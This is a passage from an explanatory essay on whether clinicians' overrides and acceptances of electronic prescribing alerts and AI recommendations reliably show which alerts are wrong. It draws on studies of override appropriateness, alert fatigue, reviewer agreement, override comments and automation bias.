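|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate alert** | Success | Non-adherence |
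| **Inappropriate alert** | Justifiable override | Unintended adverse consequence |

Non-adherence usually means the doctor ignored a warning she should have followed. An unintended adverse consequence can occur when a doctor follows a bad warning, for example by stopping a drug the patient needs. In the terms used earlier, a justifiable override is a caught error and non-adherence is a false override.

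The team tested the framework on 487 alerts about drugs prescribed to patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a trade-press report on the study, reviewers judged 391 of the alerts appropriate and the other 96 (20%) false alarms. Doctors had initially overridden 400 alerts (82%). At most 96 of those overrides were of false alarms, so at least 304 (76%) were of appropriate alerts and would be wrong if used as failure labels.

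The reviewers called only 82 of the doctors' 487 responses to alerts (17%) inappropriate. This is partly because many doctors overrode the alert first and acted on it later. They changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. Since doctors had accepted only 87 alerts at first, at least 141 of those changes followed an override. A log of only the first click would record these doctors as rejecting advice that they may have taken within a day.

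### The type of alert

Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts that doctors received while prescribing for outpatients between 2009 and 2011. The doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The team reviewed the charts for 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. In a later study of a 793-bed teaching hospital, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. On these averages, an override is only weak evidence that the doctor was right to dismiss the alert.

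The averages hide large differences between types of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), includes both studies and a third, in which Wong and colleagues checked 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units in Boston and judged 82% appropriate. The table shows the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate in each of the three.

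| Type of alert | Outpatients (Nanji) | Hospital inpatients (Nanji) | Intensive care (Wong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allergy** | 92% | 96.5% | 83% |
| **Duplicate drug** | 82% | 98% | Not studied |
| **Patient's age** | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| **Kidney function** | 12% | 2.2% | 87.5% |

An override of a drug allergy alert is strong evidence that the doctor was right to go ahead. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) studied more than 150,000 of these alerts in *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts*. Doctors overrode 81% of the alerts for inpatients and 77% of those for outpatients, and reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate. A common reason for overriding was that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

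An allergy override doesn't necessarily show the alert rule was faulty. If the record lists an allergy the patient doesn't have, the hospital needs to correct the record, because changing the rule could remove a warning other patients need.

For kidney alerts, the first two studies found the opposite. Reviewers thought doctors should have followed the great majority of the alerts they overrode, so using those overrides as failure labels would have taught a system to withhold some of its best warnings. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports a similar problem, with reviewers judging 85 of 289 kidney overrides (29%) appropriate. Most of those 85 involved a reading that had only temporarily dipped or fluctuated.

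In intensive care, however, 87.5% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate, probably because the Boston hospital had replaced its own carefully adjusted alerts with a commercial set in 2015. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in Wong and colleagues' study concerned electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium. The old system had no kidney alerts for electrolytes, and the reviewers considered the new ones clinically insignificant.

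EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a later study at the same hospital, where doctors received 37,100 kidney alerts advising a different dose and 5,095 advising them to avoid a drug, and overrode all of them. Reviewers judged only 12.5% of the dose alerts and 29.6% of the "avoid" alerts appropriate. The research team suggested several reasons, including that the new system didn't calculate the patient's level of kidney function or suggest an alternative drug. An institution that had learned from older studies to distrust kidney overrides would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this software.

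Override rates for a single alert can also vary widely between specialties. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly. Emergency staff overrode 3 of 75 warnings (4%), while rheumatology staff overrode 64 of 112 (57%). The patients' histories may explain much of this gap. Staff overrode 60% of the warnings for patients with a previous record of these painkillers and 4% for patients without one. Rheumatologists probably see more patients who have used the drugs for years, so their overrides may reflect knowledge of how those patients responded.

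### Harm after an override

Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review measured patient harm, which might seem a firmer standard than a reviewer's opinion. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) measured it in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, a study of 16,011 warnings about dangerous drug combinations. Doctors overrode 95.7% of them. They also overrode 87% of the warnings about the most severe combinations, which had previously triggered "hard stops" that block an order completely.

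Reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides they checked appropriate, but this figure depends heavily on how the team chose its sample. The reviewers checked all 193 overrides of the most severe warnings and judged just one appropriate. They checked only 371 of the 15,125 other overrides and judged 68.7% of those appropriate. Overrides of the most severe warnings therefore made up a third of the sample but about 1% of all overrides. If we weight the two groups by their actual numbers, about 68% of all overrides were appropriate.

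Patients received the drug after 423 of the overrides in the sample, and the reviewers found 29 adverse drug events, meaning injuries caused by the drug. The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones, which suggests that the reviewers' judgments reflect a real difference in risk. But about 91% of the patients given a drug after an inappropriate override had no such injury, and some patients were injured after an appropriate one, so a hospital that labelled each override by its outcome would get many of the labels wrong.

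Wong and colleagues found a larger difference in intensive care, where the odds of an adverse drug event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. The people assessing harm didn't know whether the override had been judged appropriate. They classed 52 of the 56 events as only possibly due to the drug, because critically ill patients have many other reasons to get worse. One patient had a cardiac arrest and later died after a doctor overrode a warning about combining trazodone with ritonavir. That patient had arrived with an abnormal heart tracing and was also taking another drug for agitation, so nobody could be sure the combination was the cause.

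The kidney study with the 100% override rate found five adverse drug events, four of them after inappropriate overrides. This also suggests a link between inappropriate overrides and harm, but five events are too few to estimate the size of the risk reliably.

### Alert fatigue

*Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines *alert fatigue* as a mental state that arises when alerts take too much time and mental energy, and that can cause clinicians to ignore both relevant and irrelevant alerts.

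Alert fatigue is in a sense the opposite of deference. A deferential doctor accepts a recommendation because the system made it, which hides the system's errors. A doctor with alert fatigue dismisses warnings because she has seen too many of them, so even good warnings get overridden and look like errors. In both cases, we learn little about the patient from the doctor's response.

A high rate of appropriate overrides doesn't rule out fatigue. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 alerts are needless and 100 are useful. An attentive doctor overrides 95% of the needless alerts and 10% of the useful ones, while a fatigued doctor overrides 99% of both. About 99% of the attentive doctor's overrides would be appropriate, but so would 90% of the fatigued doctor's.

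| | Needless alerts overridden | Useful alerts overridden | Override rate | Overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attentive doctor** | 855 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 86.5% | 99% |
| **Fatigued doctor** | 891 of 900 | 99 of 100 | 99% | 90% |

The fatigued doctor misses nearly every useful warning, but 90% of her overrides are still appropriate because 90% of the alerts were needless. Her overrides would make fairly accurate failure labels, but no more accurate than labelling every alert a failure.

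The Boston kidney alerts look much like this. Of the dose alerts, 12.5% were appropriate, so a doctor who ignored all of them would be right about 87.5% of the time. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the actual overrides appropriate. For the "avoid" alerts, a doctor who ignored all of them would be right about 70% of the time, and reviewers judged 76.5% of the actual overrides appropriate. The small differences presumably come from cases where the alert was reasonable but the doctor had a good reason to override it.

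We can look for fatigue by checking whether doctors respond differently to better and worse alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) did something close to this in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, using all 101,492 allergy alerts from one Alabama hospital in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. Whether the patient had received the drug before also made almost no difference (98.9% against 98.8%).

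Most of these alerts were probably needless. In 70% of them, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. The second figure is better evidence of a false alarm, because a dose given before the allergy was recorded might have caused the reaction. Neither figure proves that the patient tolerated the drug. But the medication history at least distinguishes some alerts from others, which the override log could hardly do when doctors overrode nearly everything. Masud and colleagues also report that doctors at the hospital, expecting false alarms, often picked a meaningless reason from the list to get past the window.

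A high override rate isn't proof of fatigue, though. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, warns against treating overrides as a synonym for fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, since staff may be dismissing a duplicate message or a known exception. In the intensive care units Wong and colleagues studied, doctors overrode about 97% of dose alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that older patients should avoid, so they evidently hadn't stopped reading alerts altogether.

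### The alerts that doctors accepted

McCoy, Thomas and colleagues point out in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies have evaluated only overrides. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, about 28% of all alerts led to an appropriate override and 25% to an inappropriate one. Clinicians accepted the other 47%, and nobody reviewed those acceptances. If every appropriate override means a needless alert, the share of needless alerts could be anywhere from 28% to 75%, depending on how many of the accepted alerts were needless too.

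Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed both kinds of response in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*. They worked in the Seoul emergency department that Yoo and colleagues had studied. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse examined 382 alerts, 200 of which the log counted as overridden and 182 as not overridden. They sorted them using McCoy's framework:

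| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate alert** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Inappropriate alert** | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Only 28 alerts (7.3%) were appropriate. This rate can't be generalized to the whole system, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant, and left out drug interactions. A more useful comparison is within the sample, where 7% of the alerts logged as overridden were appropriate, compared with 7.7% of the others. Reviewers could therefore infer almost nothing about whether an alert was appropriate from whether the log showed an override.

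The log also recorded many overrides as acceptances. Some doctors deleted an order after seeing the alert and then entered the same prescription again, which Park and colleagues counted as an override if it happened within 48 hours. By that standard, doctors had overridden 355 alerts, compared with 200 in the log, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances (85%) were overrides. Override rates calculated from the log alone, like Yoo and colleagues', may be too low for the same reason.

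Counting the accepted alerts in the log as successes would have been a serious mistake here. The doctors had rejected most of the alerts, and the reviewers thought over 92% were inappropriate.

### How reviewers decide

A reviewer's verdict on an override depends on the definition she uses. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 80% of the alerts appropriately displayed and 79% of the overrides appropriate, so some overrides were appropriate even though the alert was too.

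These figures are compatible because an alert counted as appropriately displayed if it followed its own rule. At least 183 of the 307 alerts must have met that standard and still been reasonable to override. For instance, the software could correctly detect two prescriptions for the same drug when the doctor had intended both. Park and colleagues used a much stricter definition, under which an alert had to suit the patient's condition and help the doctor prescribe. The gap between 80% in Saudi Arabia and 7.3% in Seoul therefore partly reflects the definitions, and doesn't show that the Saudi alerts were eleven times better.

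Reviewers also have to decide whether to trust a doctor's stated intentions. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions and initially considered 338 of the overrides (68%) appropriate. Many doctors had said they would monitor the patient, which is often a sensible alternative to changing the drug. When the team checked the charts for 121 otherwise appropriate overrides where doctors had promised monitoring, they found that it had been done in only 43. Across all 338, doctors had taken the desired action in 214. If an override is appropriate only when the doctor follows through, the rate drops from 68% to 43%.

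The sample probably makes doctors look worse than they typically are, since it came from the 62 doctors with the highest override rates. But the hospitals had already removed many unimportant warnings, so these doctors had less excuse for ignoring the rest.

The closest test of an override as a failure label comes from cases where doctors explicitly said that the alert was wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examines this reason in intensive care. Doctors chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1%. Reviewers checked the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions, and agreed with the doctor in 61 (66%). The results again depended on the type of alert:

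| Type of alert | Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Allergy** | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| **Dose** | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| **Drug interaction** | 15 | 0 |

Some of the allergy alerts were plainly mistaken. In one, staff had recorded a reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which set off a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. But the zero for drug interactions is partly due to how the reviewers judged overrides. They counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the interaction, however rare. A doctor who agreed with them on all the facts might still have called the same warning inaccurate because intensive care staff were already watching the patient's heart closely.

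Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because reviewers who call nearly everything appropriate will often agree by accident. In McCoy's test, two reviewers agreed on 85% of alerts. If each called 80% of the alerts appropriate, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which gives a kappa of about 0.53. They agreed on 78% of the doctors' responses, but a similar calculation gives a kappa of about 0.22.

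Poly and colleagues report much higher agreement between reviewers judging overrides, from 0.79 to 0.97. Reviewers in those studies typically worked from detailed criteria for each type of alert, which the teams had revised until they agreed on them. High agreement shows that reviewers can apply the same criteria consistently, but not that the criteria are right. Two reviewers who both accept "will monitor" as a good reason will agree whether or not anyone monitors the patient. Park and colleagues found lower agreement, 0.47 for alerts and 0.28 for responses, perhaps because their system didn't record why doctors had overridden an alert.

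Agreement can be worse still when reviewers assess open-ended decisions by an AI. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), clinical reviewers judged decisions that AI models had made at different points in a patient's care. Kappa was only 0.28 on whether the AI had made an error at all, 0.16 on whether the possible harm was at least moderate, and 0.04 on which decisions were unacceptable. Reviewers can check a dose against a table, but there may be several defensible ways to manage a complicated patient. A single reviewer's verdict would be an unreliable basis for labeling decisions like these as failures.

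### Alerts from learned models

Few studies have reviewed alerts from learned models in the same way, but early results suggest that these models can produce better alerts than fixed rules. *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors* covers MedAware, which uses machine learning to detect prescribing errors. Chart reviewers judged 92% of its alerts accurate and 79.7% clinically valid. The existing software would not have generated 68.2% of the alerts. An override of a MedAware alert would therefore be weaker evidence that the alert was bad than an override of a Boston kidney alert, even if the same doctor made both.

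*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how clinicians responded to a language model in everyday practice. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, worked with OpenAI to study a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red response. Red signals a serious problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

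Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was still red. This is more informative than counting clicks, because the model checks the notes again after a change. Penda also ran the model silently for clinicians who didn't have the tool, to see how often their visits would have ended in red.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool had only a slightly lower rate of unresolved red alerts than those without it. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally high quality, so a developer who treated every ignored alert as a model failure would have penalised the model for a lot of good advice. Penda considered whether clinicians had missed the alerts, had not read them, or had decided not to act. It then coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues', and the rate fell substantially.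 That suggests much of the original problem was how clinicians used the tool, although the pressure to improve their rates could also have led some to follow alerts they doubted.

Alert fatigue remains a risk even with a better model. During testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check before the clinician had finished writing, causing a run of inappropriate pop-ups. The model also gave too many red alerts for missing details in a patient's history. Penda didn't think these requests were unreasonable, but meeting them all would have meant changing how its clinicians took notes too much, so it chose a more lenient threshold. Overrides of those alerts would have been good evidence that the threshold was too strict, but not that the model had misread the notes.

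In the study, 108 physicians also rated a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors in diagnosis and treatment, without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. Their ratings can show whether care was better with the tool. But to label individual alerts, someone would still have to compare each alert with the errors in that visit, including visits where the clinician did what the model suggested.

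## Finding broken rules from override patterns and comments

A hospital can use overrides to find a faulty rule without knowing which individual overrides were right. This is the best use of override data, because evidence too weak to label one case can become strong when hundreds of cases involve the same rule.

### From cases to rules

Suppose a sound rule and a faulty rule each produce 400 alerts. 10% of the sound rule's alerts are wrong, compared with 60% of the faulty rule's. Doctors have a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 50% for both rules.

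| | Wrong alerts overridden | Correct alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound rule** | 32 of 40 | 180 of 360 | 53% |
| **Faulty rule** | 192 of 240 | 80 of 160 | 68% |

We can learn little from a single override about which rule is faulty, since doctors override most alerts from both. But with 400 alerts per rule, chance typically shifts each override rate by only about 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With four alerts per rule, chance would typically shift each rate by about 25 points, which could easily hide the gap.

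This conclusion applies only to the rule as a whole. Even for the faulty rule, 80 of the 272 overrides (29%) rejected a correct alert, so individual overrides would still be poor labels for failure.

Averaging also removes only errors that vary randomly between decisions. If most doctors wrongly think high potassium rules out an SGLT2 inhibitor, they will keep overriding a sound rule, and collecting 40,000 alerts instead of 400 will only measure their mistake more precisely. Clinicians may have shared errors like this in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts in that study rated 918 of 1,000 language model outputs behind red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

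Comparing rules by override rate can also mislead because doctors may override correct alerts from one rule more often than those from another. If the sound rule's alerts went to the wrong staff, who overrode 90% of the correct ones, its overall override rate would be 89%, and it would look worse than the faulty rule.

### Screening by override rate

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) used override data to look for problems at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital network. Of about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff in the first half of 2023, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Because the list was short, a panel of more than 30 experts could discuss the worst alerts in a single meeting.

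Eight of the 11 alerts had fired at a steady rate. The panel attributed three of these to poor design, one to overlapping workflows and four to regulation. One of the badly designed alerts prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis, such as depression, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time. They also overrode two alerts about discharge planning 86% of the time, but the hospital needed those alerts to comply with regulations.

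Al Wahsh and colleagues call all eight alerts malfunctioning, but they chose those alerts by number of overrides. They didn't check alerts with few overrides for comparison, so we can't tell how many faults this kind of screening would miss.

The other three alerts had risen sharply. One of them, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, accounted for almost 10% of overrides. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. The rise came around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks for COVID-19. Most of the overrides were at one site, where many nurses were new and thought monitoring infection control wasn't their job. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff instead. The overrides revealed a real problem, but the alert could have been right about the mismatch every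 time.

A high override rate may not stand out. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes a new alert that fired 1,866 times in five days. Staff dismissed it 91% of the time, and the hospital removed it within ten days. That rate is lower than the average for Mayo's 11 most overridden alerts, some of which Mayo had good reasons to keep. But staff also complained about the new alert and suspected it was malfunctioning.

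### The "Cranky comments" study

Doctors can often type a reason when they override an alert. At Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital network now called Mass General Brigham, a student researcher happened to notice that some of these comments sounded very frustrated. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues investigated whether such comments could reveal faulty rules.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received at least ten comments. Skye Aaron read up to 50 comments for each of those 120, 4,868 in total, and checked them against patients' charts and the rules' logic. She sorted the rules into three groups, and a second researcher reviewed her classifications.

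| Classification | What it means | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken** | At least one alert contradicted the rule's stated logic | 62 |
| **Could be improved** | The rule wasn't broken, but at least one alert ignored important information in the chart | 13 |
| **Not broken** | The reviewers found neither problem | 45 |

The comments exposed faults in 75 of the 282 rules, or about 27%. The true share of faulty rules could be higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments.

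The comments also often helped explain the fault. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one called carvedilol. One user wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The software had put carvedilol in a separate drug class that the rule didn't check. Another rule called for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, but it also fired for patients who used only cyclosporine eye drops and didn't need the tests.

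A single misfire was enough for a rule to count as broken, so many of a broken rule's alerts could still be correct. For example, one rule warned about low or missing potassium results in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It misfired when the laboratory had entered text such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number. Repairing the rule reduced its alerts from 977 a week to 474. About half of the original alerts had presumably fired as intended, and an override of one of those would have been poor evidence of a failure.

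Reading every comment takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules to bring the 75 faulty ones to the top:

- **Comment frequency:** the number of comments divided by the number of alerts.
- **Irritated words:** the share of a rule's comments that contained words, phrases or punctuation from a list suggesting frustration.
- **Naive Bayes:** the share of comments that a text classifier flagged as worth investigating. Aaron labelled ten comments per rule, and the classifier learned which words and pairs of words were more common in the comments worth investigating. The method is "naive" because it treats each of these clues as independent of the others.

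They scored each ranking by *precision*, the share of rules near the top that were faulty, and by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Random ordering would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
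| **Comment frequency** | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| **Irritated words** | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| **Naive Bayes** | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
| **Random order (expected)** | 6.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 0.5 |

Ranking by frequency did worse than chance at the top of the list. A random ordering would put eight or fewer faulty rules in the top 20 only about 2% of the time. Over the whole list, however, it was about as good as random, with an AUC barely below 0.5, and the median faulty rule ranked higher than the median sound one (56.5 compared with 71). So comment frequency seems to be useless for finding faulty rules, but we shouldn't conclude that rules with fewer comments are more likely to be faulty.

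How the reviewers classified the rules may have contributed to this result, because a rule with 50 comments to check offered more chances to spot a misfire than a rule with ten. A rule that rarely fired could have a high comment frequency but few comments for Aaron to check, so its faults would be easier to miss.

Aaron and colleagues didn't test override rates, because their frequency measure left out overrides without a comment. But override rates probably have a similar weakness, because they ignore what the comments say. "Patient declined" and "patient is already on this drug" count equally, although only the second suggests a faulty rule.

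The two better rankings may also look more accurate than they are, because Aaron used comments to decide which rules were faulty. The rankings therefore predict what a careful reader would find in the comments. A faulty rule would have counted as sound if none of its users' comments pointed to the problem.

### Reading and summarising comments

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Partners HealthCare in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used override comments from staff. Between 2019 and 2022, staff left 623,270 comments, on 1.8% of alerts at Partners and 0.9% at Vanderbilt. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so Partners decided to read them all every day instead of using a classifier. This took about an hour per working day, plus half an hour for closer clinical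 review.

Sometimes one comment was enough to find a broken rule, without a pattern of overrides, because it made a specific claim that the team could check. An anaesthesia alert warned that a patient hadn't received a beta blocker before heart surgery, and a user replied that the patient had. The team checked the chart and found that the rule's list of beta blockers was missing carvedilol, the same drug that had caused trouble in the earlier study. Correcting the list reduced the alerts by 97%.

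Most comments are less helpful. Rubins and colleagues classified a random sample of 200, half from overrides and half from a separate feedback form. In 19%, users reported that the alert had fired inappropriately. Another 22% gave a clinical exception or other reason for overriding, and 10% came from users who had accepted the alert or supplied the requested information. The feedback form also let users click a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The teams couldn't act on a frown without a comment because they couldn't tell whether the user disliked the alert or the software in general.

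Reading comments works only if staff write useful ones. At the two Saudi hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, doctors typed something for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". That left about 4,400 usable comments from more than four million overrides.

Language models can make large collections of comments easier to review. Vanderbilt staff wrote 85,886 comments in one year, and Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 3,919 of them, covering eight alerts. Two physicians summarised the same comments, and five experts rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored higher than the physicians' for completeness (3.4 compared with 2.7) and about the same for accuracy (4.5 for both), clarity and usefulness. Liu and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 could summarise a year of comments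 on 195 alerts for $8.17.

Even a good summary can leave out the detail that shows what is wrong with a rule. GPT-4 sometimes used vague categories such as "specific medical circumstances", while one physician's summary identified an inaccurate time check in a rule about blood tests. Grouping the carvedilol comment under "already receiving treatment" would have made the missing drug harder to find. Newer models would probably write better summaries, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the summaries led anyone to improve an alert. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a related project that used machine learning to find that staff dismissed some alerts because of problems later in the process.

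A learned model may have no single rule to repair, but developers can still look for repeated complaints about one type of output. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) applies this approach to an AI agent that drafts clinical notes. After clinicians complained that the drafts attributed statements to the wrong person, the developers changed the prompt to distinguish patients, clinicians and family members, and these complaints became much rarer. Across 107 pieces of feedback, the share reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30% in December. But we can't infer from this how much the agent's error rate fell, because the share would also drop if clinicians sent more praise or got tired of reporting errors.

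### Faults that leave no override

When a rule fails to fire, users have no alert to override or comment on. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Existing patients kept the old code, so the number of alerts declined only gradually. A researcher discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert didn't appear during a demonstration. By then, an estimated 9,774 alerts had failed to fire.

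The team then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired and found that one recommending lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped for 850 days. Someone had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule by accident. The team estimated that 176,708 alerts failed to appear, though far fewer children were affected because the same alert could appear several times for one child.

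Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US healthcare organisations. In 18 of them, a rule failed to fire when it should have. Users reported 37 of the malfunctions. Researchers or staff found 17 from firing data and only five from override reasons. In one case, a connection fault stopped alerts about medical imaging for four days. Nobody complained, but an automated monitor detected that the alerts had dropped from over 1,000 a day to zero.

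Monitoring the number of alerts can also miss broken rules, because a rule that never worked properly won't show a sudden drop. The designers of one rule meant it to cover all forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, but left out the low-molecular-weight forms. Patients taking those forms had never triggered the alert, so the number of alerts didn't change and there were no comments to read.

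A wrong recommendation that everyone accepts can escape both methods too. The recommendation appears as often as expected, and nobody overrides it or complains.

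## Deference and what an acceptance shows

Counting acceptances as successes makes sense only if professionals accept recommendations because they judge them to be right. They often accept them for other reasons, and researchers have measured the effect of some of these by deliberately showing professionals wrong advice.

### Routes to acceptance

Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Suppose the doctor goes along with the tool and orders a biopsy. The log would record an acceptance, and it would record the same thing in each of these cases:

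- She had already judged the lump suspicious and would have ordered the biopsy anyway (independent agreement).
- She couldn't tell what it was, but she knew that the tool had a better record than hers on similar scans (reasoned trust).
- She gave the tool more weight than its record deserved and overlooked signs of a cyst (automation bias).
- She was running late and didn't look closely (saving effort).
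- She thought the tool was wrong but didn't want to have to defend ignoring it (avoiding the cost of an override).

Only independent agreement is the kind of endorsement a label requires. In the other four cases, the doctor defers to the tool, ordering the biopsy because the tool suggested it. In the last case, she disagrees with the recommendation she accepts.

Toro-Tobon points out that if this doctor overrode the tool, she would have to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the lump turned out to be cancer, she could be liable for the delay. Even if she were 95% sure it was harmless, she might order the biopsy to protect herself. The log would then record her as accepting a suspicion she considers 5% likely.

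The law doesn't always favour acceptance, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, explains that doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has reportedly received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

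In the kidney disease trial, doctors had to pick a reason when they overrode a recommendation but not when they accepted one. Sánchez describes a proposal that doctors should record a reason in both cases, and that "the system said so" shouldn't count as one. Accepting and overriding would then take about the same effort, and the log would include some information about why doctors accepted. But doctors in a hurry could still type something meaningless, as many did when they overrode alerts at the two Saudi hospitals.

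### Why sensible deference is also a problem

Deferring to an AI is sometimes the best thing a doctor can do. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor working alone is right 85% of the time, and she can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. If she accepts all of them, 50 of her next 1,000 patients will get the wrong treatment, compared with 150 if she relies on her own judgment.

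Suppose an equally skilled colleague accepts everything from an AI that is right only 70% of the time. He makes 300 errors instead of 150, a clear case of automation bias. But both doctors' logs show 1,000 acceptances and no overrides, so nobody could tell from them which AI was better or which doctor was right to trust his AI.

An acceptance is evidence that a recommendation was right only if the doctor is more likely to accept right recommendations than wrong ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommended doses, 90% were right, but an accepted dose had a 95% chance of being right (810 out of 850). If the doctors had accepted everything, the chance would have stayed at 90%, whether they did so out of laziness or because they had studied the AI's record carefully.

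Teaching professionals to trust only accurate systems won't make their acceptances more informative. It may make them less informative, because the more accurate an AI becomes, the more reasonable it is to accept its recommendations without checking them.

### Errors of commission and omission

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated cockpit systems and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, someone follows wrong automated advice despite other information that contradicts it. In an error of *omission*, someone misses a problem because the system didn't alert them to it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies the same distinction to psychologists who use AI.

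Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known medical experiment on commission errors, which Sánchez describes in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

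| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

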